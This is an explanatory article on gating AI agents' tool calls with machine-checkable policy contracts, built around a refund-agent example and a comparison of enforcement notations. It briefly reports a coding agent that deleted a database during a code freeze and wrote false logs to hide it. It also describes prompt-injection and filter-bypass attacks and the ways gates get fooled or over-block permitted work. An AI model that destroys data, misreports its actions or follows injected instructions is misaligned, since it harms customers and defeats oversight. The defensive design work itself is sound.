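# Gating AI agent actions with policy contracts and explanation requirements

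## What a gate and a policy contract are

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are software functions that look things up, move money, change records or delete data. A gate is a component between the agent and its tools. It checks each call the agent proposes and then allows it, blocks it, or escalates it, which means holding it until a person decides. The gate applies a policy contract, which is a machine-readable statement of which actions the agent may take, under which conditions, and what must accompany them. The contract can require an explanation for high-stakes actions, meaning actions that are hard to reverse, harmful if wrong, or decisive for a person's rights or livelihood.

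The idea is much older than language models. Operating systems have long checked what programs may do with files and memory, and the theory that researchers now apply to agents comes largely from computer security papers published between 1975 and 2003.

### How an agent acts

An online retailer might use an agent to handle refunds, with tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds, and closing accounts. Suppose a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked. The retailer's software sends the model a block of text containing its standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the three tools, and the conversation so far. The model returns more text, which may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here, a tool call could name the refund tool and give the order number, the amount of $64.00, and the card to refund.

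At that point no money has moved. The software around the model still has to read the request and call the payment system. It then adds the result to the text that the model receives next, and the cycle starts again. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) builds its account of agents on this loop, while noting that the field has no standard definition of an agent. The gap between the proposal and its execution is the part of the loop that is useful for gating.

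The retailer's policy is short:

- Before any refund or account closure, the agent must have authenticated the customer, and the customer must have confirmed the action.
- A refund goes only to the card that paid for the order.
- A refund of up to $200 goes through automatically.
- Above $200 and up to $2,000, a manager has to approve it.
- Above $2,000, the answer is no.

The easiest place to put these rules is the system prompt. There they share an input with the customer's messages and only influence which output the model is likely to produce. The payment system doesn't check the rule about the original card and will pay whatever card the call names. A gate checks the same rule on the only path from the agent to the payment system. If the check fails, the call isn't sent, whatever text led the model to propose it. "A system prompt can describe a boundary. It cannot enforce one," says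 Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. His company builds such controls, so he has an interest in the claim, but it follows from how the agent loop works.

How much this matters depends on how often models break rules they have been given. Many of the measurements come from two benchmarks. τ²-bench gives a customer-service agent a written company policy and a simulated customer, in domains such as airline and retail, and scores whether the database ends up in the correct state. AgentDojo gives an agent everyday tasks such as banking and travel booking, plants an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads during the task (prompt injection), and scores both whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attacker's goal is achieved.

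Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *NOMOS* that an ungated 26-billion-parameter model broke the policy in 66.3% of its state-changing calls on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, or 36.8% under a looser reading of the policy's confirmation rule. Hong and colleagues counted whole task executions instead, and found that the share that broke rules stated in the prompt ranged from 20% (GPT-5 on τ²-bench) to 78% (GPT-5 on medical-record tasks with a manipulative user).

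Stronger models do better on τ²-bench, where the rate Hong and colleagues measured fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5, and newer models would presumably go lower. But a retailer that issues 5,000 refunds a day with a 1% violation rate still issues 50 that break policy, and some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, survey 52 incidents with language models and agents, including one in which a coding agent dropped a database during a code freeze and then produced false logs that hid the deletion. They claim that a control outside the model could have prevented or softened such failures. This is a counterfactual judgment, but it is hard to dispute in the database case, since a permission check on destructive commands would have been enough.

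### Older principles

Much of the thinking goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on how computers can protect stored information from unauthorised use. Writers on agents have adopted several of its design principles with little change.

Complete mediation means that every attempt at access goes through the check, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose the retailer later adds a tool that grants store credit, or one that edits the price of a past order. Both give money away, and a gate that checks only refund calls will miss them. Schneider makes the same point in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) about a rule against sending messages. A program may have many ways to send one, some of them obscure, and the rule holds only if its author has found them all.

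Under fail-safe defaults, the gate blocks an action unless a stated condition allows it. If the order database is down and the gate cannot look up which card the customer used, it blocks the refund. If someone adds a tool without writing a rule for it, the gate blocks that tool. The drawback is that any gap in the information the gate needs leads to a refusal, and some of those refusals will affect customers with valid claims.

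Least privilege gives each party the minimum access that its task needs. Schneider argued that policies written in an application's own terms can define this minimum much more precisely than an operating system can. For example, an operating system can grant or deny access to the payments file, while a policy contract can allow an agent to issue refunds of up to $200 to the card used for the payment, if the customer has confirmed.

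Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes something close to escalation, called a "prescript". This is a rule that people must follow before they get access to an object, which gives a human the chance to judge whether they need that access.

Security engineers also separate the point that decides from the point that enforces. The enforcement point lies on the path to the tool and can stop a call, while the decision point determines whether to stop it. In the refund system, the enforcement point is a thin wrapper around the payment call. It should only intercept the call, pass it on for a decision, and execute it if the decision is an explicit "allow". The decision can come from fixed rules, a guard model (a language model or classifier that judges the call) or a manager, and the retailer can swap one for another without changing the payment code. Schneider divides his monitors the same way,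 with one mechanism to detect the program's next step and forward it, and another to determine whether the policy allows that step.

The split helps show what a guarantee covers. A call is blocked just as completely whether a guard model or a fixed rule blocks it, but the two verdicts differ in how far anyone can trust them.

Neither point works if the agent can interfere with it. For example, if the gate looks for the customer's confirmation in an order record that the agent can edit, the agent can supply the confirmation itself. Credentials raise the same problem. The design that Assaraf describes to Help Net Security never gives the agent unrestricted credentials, so the agent can decide on an action but cannot carry it out alone.

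### What a monitor can enforce

Anyone who writes a contract will sooner or later want a rule that no gate can enforce. Schneider's paper explains why. He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break the policy, with no knowledge of what it would do next or might have done instead. Write σ for a run, that is, a sequence of steps, and p(σ) for "this run complies". Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets these conditions:

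- It judges each run on its own. A set of runs complies exactly when p(σ) holds for every σ in the set.
- A broken run stays broken. If p fails for a partial run τ, it fails for every continuation of τ.
- Every violation shows up at some finite point. If p(σ) fails, there is a number i such that p already fails for the first i steps of σ.

Policies that meet all of these are called safety properties, which informally means that nothing bad ever happens. "No refund goes to a card other than the one charged" is a safety property. A refund to another card breaks the rule at a definite step, and it still counts as a violation whatever happens later.

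A monitor can never detect a violation of the rule "every customer with a valid claim gets a refund", because a customer who has no money yet may still get it later in the run. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken payment. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can simply stop. Deadlines only partly help. A monitor can enforce a limit on program steps by halting the program before it exceeds the limit, but halting the program does not stop a fourteen-day limit from running out.

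Rules that compare runs also fall outside. A retailer may want its agent to treat customers in two towns alike, but no single conversation can break that rule by itself. (Schneider's example is information flow, where the question whether a secret has leaked depends on what the output would have been had the secret been different.)

So a gate can stop wrong refunds from going out, but it can't ensure that the right ones are issued. A partial workaround is to check the agent's claims of completion. Ng and colleagues want the software around an agent to reject any such claim until it has evidence that a program can check, such as a test run or a difference between two versions of a file. At the refund desk, the agent would never report a refund as paid before the payment system shows the payment, which is again a safety property. The customer may still be waiting for the money, but the case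 stays open.

Schneider's monitors can use the whole history of a run, as in his example of a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. The refund policy needs this history too. An agent without approval for a $900 refund might issue five refunds of $180, each under the automatic limit. All five comply if the limit applies to each call, but the second needs a manager's approval if the limit applies to the total for an order. A gate can enforce either version, but someone has to specify which one the retailer meant.

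### Soundness and transparency

Schneider points out a problem with his own result. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy than the intended one also enforces the intended one, because the intended policy allows every run that the monitor allows. The strictest policy permits nothing, so a refund desk that refuses every refund would satisfy a rule against refunding the wrong card.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) therefore require two things of a monitor. Let σ be the sequence of actions the program proposes and σ′ the sequence that takes effect.

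- **Soundness:** p(σ′) holds, whatever σ was. No violating run gets through.
- **Transparency:** if p(σ) holds, then σ′ ≅ σ. A run that already complied comes out with its meaning unchanged.

The sign ≅ stands for an equivalence that depends on the system. For instance, closing a file twice may count as equivalent to closing it once. Ligatti and colleagues also define a stricter version, precise enforcement, in which the monitor must pass each action of a compliant run before it examines the next.

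A monitor that has to meet only the first demand enforces the policy "conservatively" in their terms, and they observe that a monitor can conservatively enforce any policy by outputting nothing. Over-restriction, the tendency of a gate to block or escalate more than its policy requires, falls into this category. By these definitions, an over-strict gate has failed at half its job, though people tend to say it erred on the side of caution. The policy permitted the $64 refund, so the gate did not carry out the policy when it failed to let the refund through.

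Schneider's monitors end the run at the first bad step. Ligatti and colleagues add monitors that can drop a single action and let the program continue, monitors that can insert actions, and "edit automata" that can do both. The gates in the two 2026 studies of violation rates drop single calls. The agent receives an error message, and the conversation continues. This is much better for the customer, because an agent that proposes a $900 refund too early can still get the approval, whereas ending the session would also leave the customer's other questions unanswered.

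Ligatti and colleagues prove that Schneider's limit still holds for monitors that can drop or insert actions, if a program may attempt any sequence of actions, which is the prudent assumption about an agent. The policies these monitors can precisely enforce are then exactly the safety properties. They can enforce some further policies if σ′ only has to be equivalent to σ.

The theory fits agents imperfectly. It models the order of actions but not their timing. If the gate sends a $64 refund to a manager, who approves it two days later while the agent does nothing else, the sequence is unchanged and the gate counts as transparent. The customer has still waited two days, so any practical count of over-restriction has to include needless escalations. The theory also treats the proposed sequence as fixed, while an agent reads the gate's error message and changes its plan. Once a gate has blocked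 a call, what the agent would have done otherwise is partly guesswork.

### The four outcomes of a decision

For a single call, soundness and transparency come down to whether the policy permits the call and whether the gate lets it through.

| | The policy permits the call | The policy forbids the call |
|---|---|---|
| **The gate lets it through** | **Right allow.** An authenticated customer confirms a $64 refund, and the money goes back to the card that paid. | **Missed violation.** The $64 goes to a new card number that the customer typed into the chat. |
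| **The gate stops it** | **Wrongful block.** The customer wrote "go ahead", the gate looks only for the word "yes", and the refund fails. | **Right block.** The agent proposes a refund of $2,400, and the gate refuses it. |

A sound gate misses no violations, and a transparent gate never blocks an action wrongly. Missed violations are false negatives and wrongful blocks are false positives, where "positive" means that the gate has raised an alarm.

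The gate should escalate a $900 refund by holding the call for a manager. Letting it through without approval is a missed violation, and refusing it outright is a wrongful block, because the policy lets a manager decide. Escalating the $64 refund falls between a correct approval and a wrongful block. The customer may well still get the money, but a manager has spent time on a refund the policy already allowed.

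The two errors rarely do equal harm, and the balance between them differs by tool. A $64 refund to the wrong card loses $64. Closing the wrong account could erase a customer's order history, which the retailer may be unable to restore, so a slightly overstrict gate is easier to defend for closures than for small refunds. A retailer that sets one level of strictness for all three tools will make it too strict or too lenient for at least one of them.

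Which cell a call belongs in also depends on what the policy means. Suppose the agent announces refunds on two items, the customer says "yes" once, and the agent issues both. If the policy requires a confirmation for each refund, the gate should block the second. If one "yes" covers everything the agent announced, the same block is wrongful. This choice moves Yu and colleagues' airline figure from 66.3% to 36.8% on the same recorded calls.

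## Writing the contract

Writing the contract means settling in advance questions such as whether one "yes" covers two refunds. If the retailer never decides, the gate's software will still do something when the second call arrives. The contract is longer than the retailer's five-line refund policy because it has to spell out for a program what staff fill in themselves.

### What a contract has to cover

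The contract starts with a list of tools that gives each tool's name, arguments and what it changes. The gate blocks any tool that isn't on the list, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) argues that a gate depends on truthful tool descriptions, so these need to be signed or checked.

The writer next sets the conditions on each call. A precondition blocks a call until some fact holds (the customer has logged in), and a prohibition blocks a call while some fact holds (a refund on this account is still waiting for a manager). Adding a "not" turns either into the other, but they tend to fail differently when the gate can't establish the fact. If the login service is down, the precondition stays unmet and the gate blocks the call. But a carelessly written prohibition lets the call through if the refund queue is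 down, because the gate finds no waiting refund.

In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) uses the contract to keep an agent from treating missing evidence as a "no", such as diagnosing "no outage" because it cannot reach the monitoring data. The contract lists the evidence that each decision needs, and the software gives every item one of four statuses: resolved, empty match (the lookup worked and found nothing), lookup error, or stale. If any required item is unresolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and must name what is missing. Whether an empty match counts as a real "no" depends on the source. If the retailer's shops record refunds in a separate system, an empty result online doesn't prove that nobody has refunded the order.

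To enforce a limit on an argument, the gate compares a value in the call with a fixed number, such as $2,000, or with a record, such as the card used to pay. If the limit depends on a record, the gate has to fetch that record itself.

Other rules depend on earlier calls. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give four examples: a refund only after a policy check, no changes to a file after an anti-money-laundering check, at most two transfers, and no outgoing message after the agent has read untrusted content unless someone reconfirms it. For each rule, they built a run that breaks it even though each call is legitimate on its own, so a gate that checks one call at a time misses all four violations.

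The contract also sorts calls by risk, because the retailer will want to require more for an account closure than for a lookup. Sorting calls is better than sorting tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that a tool for sending money is safe or dangerous depending on the recipient, and that even a read-only tool is high-risk if it reads health records.

A high tier can require a person to approve the call. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a policy system built at IBM. An early filter blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. An attacker then rephrases the request and gets past the filter, and the agent writes code to drop the database. The approval step pauses the run because it checks the tools that the code would call, not the wording of the request.

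The last part of the contract is the response to a violation. Song distinguishes escalating from abstaining, which means withholding the action and admitting that the evidence is lacking, and from clarifying, which means asking the customer what they meant. If a refund desk logs all three as "refused", its staff can't tell whether they need a more reliable database, more managers or a better question.

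### The refund agent's contract

The rule numbers below are permanent, as Song recommends. If the retailer drops a rule, nobody reuses its number, so old logs and tests still point to the right rule.

**Refund agent contract, version 1**

- **Tools.** `look_up_order`, `issue_refund`, `close_account`. Block any other tool.
- **R1 (precondition).** The login service has identified the customer, and the order or account in the call belongs to that customer. This applies to all three tools.
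- **R2 (precondition).** Before a refund or closure, the customer has seen what will happen, including any amount and card, and has confirmed it. One confirmation covers one call.
- **R3 (argument limit).** A refund goes to the card that paid for the order.
- **R4 (argument limit).** The refunds on an order never add up to more than the price paid.
- **R5 (history).** Add the proposed refund to the earlier refunds on the order. If the total is up to $200, allow the call. Above $200 and up to $2,000, hold it for a manager. Above $2,000, block it.
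- **R6 (prohibition).** No account closure while a refund on that account is waiting for a manager.
- **R7 (evidence).** The gate has itself read the records that these rules mention within the last five minutes. If a lookup fails, block the call.
- **R8 (risk tier).** Lookups are low-risk and automatic refunds are medium-risk. Refunds that need a manager and all closures are high-stakes, and the agent must attach an explanation.
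- **R9 (violations).** After a block, the agent receives the rule number and what is missing, and may try again. Only a manager's explicit approval releases a held call.

Several of these requirements aren't in the retailer's policy. The retailer didn't specify whose orders the agent may look up, or that a refund can't exceed the price, because clerks don't need to be told. Without R4, the agent could refund $150 for a $64 kettle and still meet every other requirement. Someone added R6 after noticing that two permitted actions, a pending refund and a closure, could together leave the customer without their money.

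The gate allows the refund for the $64 kettle. The customer has logged in, the order is theirs, and they answered "yes" when the agent named the amount and the card. The card in the call matches the payment record. There are no earlier refunds, so the total is $64, which equals the price paid and is below $200.

In another conversation, a customer has returned parts of a $900 espresso machine. The agent refunded $180 ten minutes ago and now proposes refunding another $180 to the same card. The customer has confirmed again, so the call satisfies R1 to R4. R5 adds the two refunds, for a total of $360, so the gate holds the call for a manager. R8 also requires an explanation, which the first refund didn't need.

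The last call is for a $180 refund on a $240 set of pans, and the refund history lookup times out. R7 blocks the call, because a program that treats "no answer" as "no earlier refunds" would compute a total of $180 and pay. The agent should tell the customer that it can't check the order right now, not that they have no claim.

### The same rule in different notations

The manager who signs off the contract can read it in plain English, but the gate needs a version it can execute. Several notations exist for this, and two rules from the refund policy show how they differ: every refund must go to the card used for the purchase, and a refund above $200 needs a manager's approval.

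#### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, propose a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement.

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    total_over_200
    !manager_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to issue a refund, the gate evaluates both predicates, and if both are true it pauses and asks a person. A second rule would compare the cards. The grammar offers little else. A writer can negate a predicate or list several that must all hold. Most of the logic is in the predicates, which are Python functions that receive the user's request and the run so far. They can run any Python code, so `total_over_200` can add up earlier refunds or query a database.

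But a manager who reads the rule has to trust the code behind the predicate's name. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a robot-control agent, the predicate `is_into_wettable_object` was a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. With the rules in place, the agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories and completed 54% of the safe ones, compared with 59% without rules.

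Contract writers also need to be careful with the word "user." In Wang and colleagues' example, the user sends money from their own account, and the rule requires them to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. At a refund desk, the user is the customer, who will readily approve the $900, so the retailer has to send the question to a manager.

AgentSpec rules can fire when the agent's surroundings change, as well as on tool calls, and can respond with an action of their own. For example, one rule for a self-driving car sets new distances for following and overtaking when the vehicle in front comes within ten metres. A rule can also make the model re-examine its plan. If no rule fires, the action goes ahead, so a tool is ungated if everyone forgot to write a rule for it.

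#### Progent

Progent blocks by default. Shortened a little, its version of the refund rule is:

```
allow issue_refund
    when { amount ≤ 200 and card == "4417" }

forbid issue_refund
    when { 200 < amount and amount ≤ 2000 and card == "4417" }
    fallback request user inspection
```

The gate collects the rules for the tool and sorts them by priority number, putting "forbid" before "allow" in a tie. The first rule whose condition holds decides whether the call is allowed. If no condition holds, the gate blocks the call. It therefore blocks a refund of $2,400 or a refund to a different card even though no rule specifically forbids either one. After a block, the fallback determines whether the software ends the run, asks the user, or returns a message so that the agent can try something else.

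The conditions test only the arguments of the present call, and nobody knows at the start of a conversation that the card ends in 4417. Progent handles this by changing the policy during the run. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks a banking agent to pay Apple. At first the policy allows a transfer to any recipient. Once a trusted lookup has returned Apple's account number, it allows only that one. The retailer could do the same with the card, and could lower the $200 after every refund to keep a running total. The history then sits in the code that updates the rules, where a reader of the rules won't see it. (A language model can also write the rules and the updates, which gives up the guarantee.)

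A language this limited is easy to analyse. Progent comes with a checker that warns the writer when two rules for the same tool could both apply to one call. Such a check would be very hard for AgentSpec's arbitrary Python functions. Shi and colleagues also report that the rules only slightly reduce the number of tasks agents complete.

#### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, are more interested in how reliably an agent keeps its contract over a whole session. They define a contract as

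`C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)`

`P` contains preconditions, which apply only to the session's starting state. It can include "the customer has logged in" if login comes before the chat, but not "a manager has approved this refund". The `I` sets contain invariants, which should hold throughout the session, and the `G` sets contain governance rules about tool use and spending. `R` is a recovery map that gives corrective actions for a broken soft rule in a given state.

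The refund rule belongs in `G_hard`: the card in the call is the one that paid, and if the total exceeds $200, a manager's approval is on record. A soft rule at the same desk might be that the agent gives the customer a reference number, and the recovery map would have it send the number when it forgets. Hard rules have no entry in the map, because a single hard violation already breaches the contract. (How well agents recover in practice is a separate dispute.)

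At each step t, `C_hard(t)` is the share of hard rules that hold and `C_soft(t)` is the share of soft rules that hold. An agent satisfies the contract for given values of p, δ and k if, in sessions that meet the preconditions:

- with probability at least p, `C_hard(t) = 1` at every step;
- with probability at least p, whenever `C_soft(t)` falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

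With ten soft rules, δ = 0.1 and k = 2, the agent may leave one soft rule broken indefinitely. If it breaks a second, it has two steps to correct one of the two violations.

None of the other notations can express this kind of tolerance or a probability. These would help the retailer decide whether an agent is good enough to put into service, but they don't help much with today's $900 refund, where the gate needs a yes or a no and only the hard rules supply one. The evaluation also covers each step separately, so the state must already include the total refunded so far.

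#### ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent is the strongest of these for rules about the order and history of actions. Its contracts are temporal logic formulas about the trace, the sequence of the agent's actions. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep as long as the assumption holds. In the formulas, G means "always" and U means "until".

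```
Assumption:   G payments_up
Guarantee:    G (refund → card = paying_card)
         and  ( (¬large_refund U approval)  or  G ¬large_refund )
```

The last line forbids large refunds until an approval arrives. "Until" requires the approval to arrive eventually, so the second half of the line covers conversations with no large refund. Without that half, a conversation only about delivery times would violate the contract.

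The line also doesn't require a new approval for each large refund. The first approval satisfies the "until" permanently, so a second $900 refund on a different order would go through. Because the rule applies exactly as written, the retailer has to add that each large refund uses up its approval.

During a run, every contract has one of three verdicts:

- **Idle:** the assumption has failed, and nothing that happens later can repair it.
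- **Fail:** the guarantee has failed beyond repair, and the assumption has not.
- **Active:** neither has happened.

In Xiao and colleagues' example, refunds need prior approval and may not exceed $42. After the approval arrives, the agent proposes $50, and the verdict drops to "fail" before the refund executes. If the payment service had broken the assumption, the verdict would have been "idle". The gate stops the event in both cases, but the retailer knows from the verdict whether to check the agent or the payment service. The gate blocks the call by default, but a contract can also have it substitute a safe alternative or ask a person.

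A contract can be active even if the agent hasn't yet done everything it should. Suppose the agent must eventually message the customer after every refund. Schneider's result implies that no monitor can declare this rule broken while the conversation is still going. ContrAgent therefore leaves the contract active, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send the message. The writer can also require the message as the agent's next action, in which case the gate rejects anything else. Progent's rules and the hard rules of Agent Behavioral Contracts can't directly express a duty to follow up. AgentSpec could approximate one with a rule that fires when the task ends.

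#### Rego, Cedar and the Agent Control Specification

Rego and Cedar are general policy languages that companies use to decide who may access what, and they predate the current interest in agents. In Rego the refund rule could look like this:

```
default verdict := "deny"

total := input.refunded_so_far + input.amount

verdict := "allow" if {
    input.card == input.paying_card
    total <= 200
}

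verdict := "escalate" if {
    input.card == input.paying_card
    total > 200
    total <= 2000
}
```

This covers the card, both limits and the running total, and a manager could probably follow it. But the rule's decision depends entirely on its input. Microsoft describes both languages as mature and expressive, and points out that neither has a model of how an agent works. The Rego file doesn't determine when the software consults the rule, who fills in `refunded_so_far`, or what happens after "escalate".

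Microsoft's Agent Control Specification supplies these missing parts. A configuration file called the manifest attaches policies to any of eight points: start-up, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, the final output, and shutdown. The refund rule would run before a tool call. The software around the agent gives the policy a snapshot of the session, and classifiers or other services can add evidence. The policy then returns "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate". If the policy or the evidence fails to load, the check fails closed, so the agent can't proceed.

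The specification can therefore govern text as well as tool calls, and it can attach labels to data. Microsoft's example is an access token for the messaging service Slack. Using it to post a meeting summary is harmless until the agent has read a confidential document. To catch that change, a rule has to check the document's label as well as the token. However, each check is independent of earlier ones, so the snapshot has to include any relevant history. If the retailer's software leaves an earlier refund out of the snapshot, the policy will return "allow" for a call that needed a manager's approval.

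For the refund desk, Rego or Progent would probably be enough. The payment system already records approvals and past refunds, so the contract can enforce "approval before refund" by looking up whether the refund has an approval on file. Temporal logic is more useful when no database records the relevant history, such as whether the agent has read an email from a stranger.

### How much of a policy fixed rules can enforce

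This seems to hold for real policies. Hong and colleagues split the policies of three benchmarks into individual requirements and examined whether ordinary program code could enforce each one. They considered six mechanisms: checks on a call's arguments, fixed formats for the model's output, confirmation by the user, response templates, temporal logic, and tracking where information flows.

| Policy | Requirements that fixed rules can enforce |
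|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 42 of 51 |
| In-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records assistant (MedAgentBench) | 34 of 57 |
| All three | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple mechanisms, most often a check on the arguments before the call. The other five, all from the medical policy, need temporal logic or information tracking.

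The share may be lower than 74% for an ordinary company's policy. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks and found only seven with requirements precise enough to verify, and the customer-service and in-car policies are from those seven. Language models generated the medical policy, partly from a prompt that asked for verifiable rules, and it still has the lowest share. A policy full of phrases like "use good judgment" would have a lower share. However, Hong and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because someone may find mechanisms they didn't consider.

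The requirements that were hard to express in code fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as staying neutral. Some forbid the agent to make things up. Some set the order of a conversation, such as asking for the traveller's details before the trip's. The rest depend on common sense. For example, one rule forbids offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, and code can't determine what counts as asking.

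A writer can sometimes reword such a rule so that a program can check it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but that would turn away a customer who wrote "you ruined my holiday and I want something for it". R2 in the refund contract has the same weakness if the gate looks for a fixed word. It would be better for the software to show the amount and the card next to a button, and for R2 to require a click.

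Rewording the contract can't establish whether the kettle is cracked, and nothing in R1 to R9 requires anyone to check. The retailer has in effect decided to believe customers on claims up to $200 and to have a manager judge larger ones.

### What slips past the rules

A contract can't judge meaning, and it also can't decide anything that depends on facts the gate can't access. When Xiao and colleagues turned the τ²-bench policies into contracts, they kept the 37 rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that need facts from the company's database. A gate with access to the database could enforce some of the omitted rules, as R3 does with the payment record. But it would still rely on that record and on the surrounding software to report every call.

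Some calls do harm only in combination. Suppose a customer has ten orders, and the agent refunds $180 on each in one afternoon. Every refund goes to the right card, the customer confirms each one, and no order's refund reaches $200. The retailer pays out $1,800 without a manager seeing any of it. A daily refund limit per customer would catch this, as R6 catches the closure with a pending refund, but someone has to think of the rule first.

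Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope a related problem, in which an attacker persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several that the user would accept. The purchase is within the agent's permissions, so it violates no rule.

Xiao and colleagues' analysis of the attacks ContrAgent missed gives some idea of how often each of these gaps matters. (ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three work.) On recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the missed attacks, 82% involved no malicious tool call. They distracted the agent from its task or did damage in the text of its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

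ContrAgent also caught 87% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a collection of 571 safe and unsafe agent records. The paper describes the missed records as "semantic rather than procedural", meaning that the danger lay in their content and no check on tool calls could have found it.

The misses on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, have a different cause. ContrAgent caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded violations. When Xiao and colleagues supplied perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded, the fact that mattered most to the verdicts, the figure rose only to 75.4%. They conclude that ContrAgent interpreted the calls correctly and that the remaining quarter of violations involved requirements the contracts didn't cover. In live runs on the same benchmark, ContrAgent scored 98% at stopping forbidden tasks, so a good result in live tests doesn't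 show that the contract is complete. Unlike the misses on R-Judge, many of these gaps should be fixable by adding the missing rules from the written procedures.

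## Compiling a written policy into rules and testing the rules

Adding missing rules by hand gets tedious when the written policy runs to hundreds of lines, as the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench do. A language model can draft the rules, but it makes mistakes that a human reader of the policy wouldn't. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. One drafted rule blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could have got past its first step.

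Yu and colleagues counted such mistakes while building NOMOS, a compiler that turns a written policy into rules once, before the agent goes into service. The gate then applies the rules without calling a model. They work for Corners, a company that keeps the compiler proprietary. They have published the rules it produced and reports on each compilation, so outsiders can inspect the results but can't regenerate them.

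### From sentences to rules

NOMOS works in four passes, called parse, extract, resolve and materialize. The parse pass is ordinary code that splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.

The extract pass is the only one that uses a language model. The model, which has 26 billion parameters, proposes candidate rules for each clause, but it can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list. Ordinary code then determines from the condition whether the rule is a precondition or a prohibition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some were backwards, blocking the case that the policy permits. Yu and colleagues report that this error disappeared once they restricted the model to a fixed vocabulary.

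The model's answers vary from run to run, even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. NOMOS therefore runs the extraction five times and keeps a rule only if a majority of the runs agree on its type, condition and tool.

The resolve pass checks each candidate rule against the list of conditions and the tool descriptions, and repairs or rejects any that can't work. The materialize pass writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from. It also writes a report of every repair and rejection. When the gate later blocks a call, it returns the rule's identifier and the policy sentence so the agent can change its plan.

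A person still has to write the list of conditions, which has 34 entries for three τ²-bench domains. Each entry needs a small program that evaluates the condition, plus lists of the tools that can clear it and the arguments it reads. A policy clause that fits no entry can't become a rule, so for the refund agent, someone would have to write "the card in the call differs from the card that paid" before the model could choose it.

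One sentence in the airline policy is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The model proposed a prohibition on the tool that updates flights, with the condition that the cabin is basic economy. In the resolve pass, NOMOS confirmed that the condition is on the list, that the tool exists, and that the tool takes the reservation number that the condition needs. The rule went into service. (It is also slightly wrong, in a way that none of these checks could detect.)

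At run time, the gate evaluates conditions against a store of facts. Only fields in real tool results and the user's messages can change the store, so the agent can't add facts by asserting them. If an attacker's text persuades the agent to claim that the customer approved a transfer, the gate still has no record of an approval.

The gate accepts a confirmation for only one attempt. In one airline conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, the booking failed because of a data-format error, and the agent tried the same booking again. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent apologised and transferred the customer to a person. Yu and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agent that retries silently can end up doing something the customer didn't approve. But a gate that compared the retry with the approved details could have let this booking through.

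The store also accepts whatever the tools return. Yu and colleagues' banking rules allow payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, so an attacker could become an allowed payee by first sending the customer a small payment. The published results don't test this attack, because the attacks in AgentDojo can only edit text in existing records.

### Rules that cannot work

The resolve pass found these defects among the candidates for the two domains:

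| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Free those tools |
| The rule demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 | Limit it to tools that change something |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | Detach the rule from that tool |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | Reject |
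| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 | Reject |
| **Total** | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** | |

The authentication rule is an example of the first defect. NOMOS keeps the rule but exempts the two tools that look up a customer by email or by name and postcode. The second defect would have made the agent ask for approval before checking whether a flight was on time.

Five of the eight airline candidates with a missing argument attached a condition about travel insurance to the tool for changing flights, which has no argument that the condition could read. On τ²-bench, such a rule blocks its tool permanently, but in the AgentDojo version of NOMOS, a prohibition with a missing argument never blocks anything. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through a rule of this kind. After the condition was replaced with a broader one, none did, but the agent also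 completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

One example of the fourth defect is a rule that required authentication in the airline domain, which has no authentication tool. A human reader would assume the requirement is met or ignore it, but a gate would refuse every call the rule covers.

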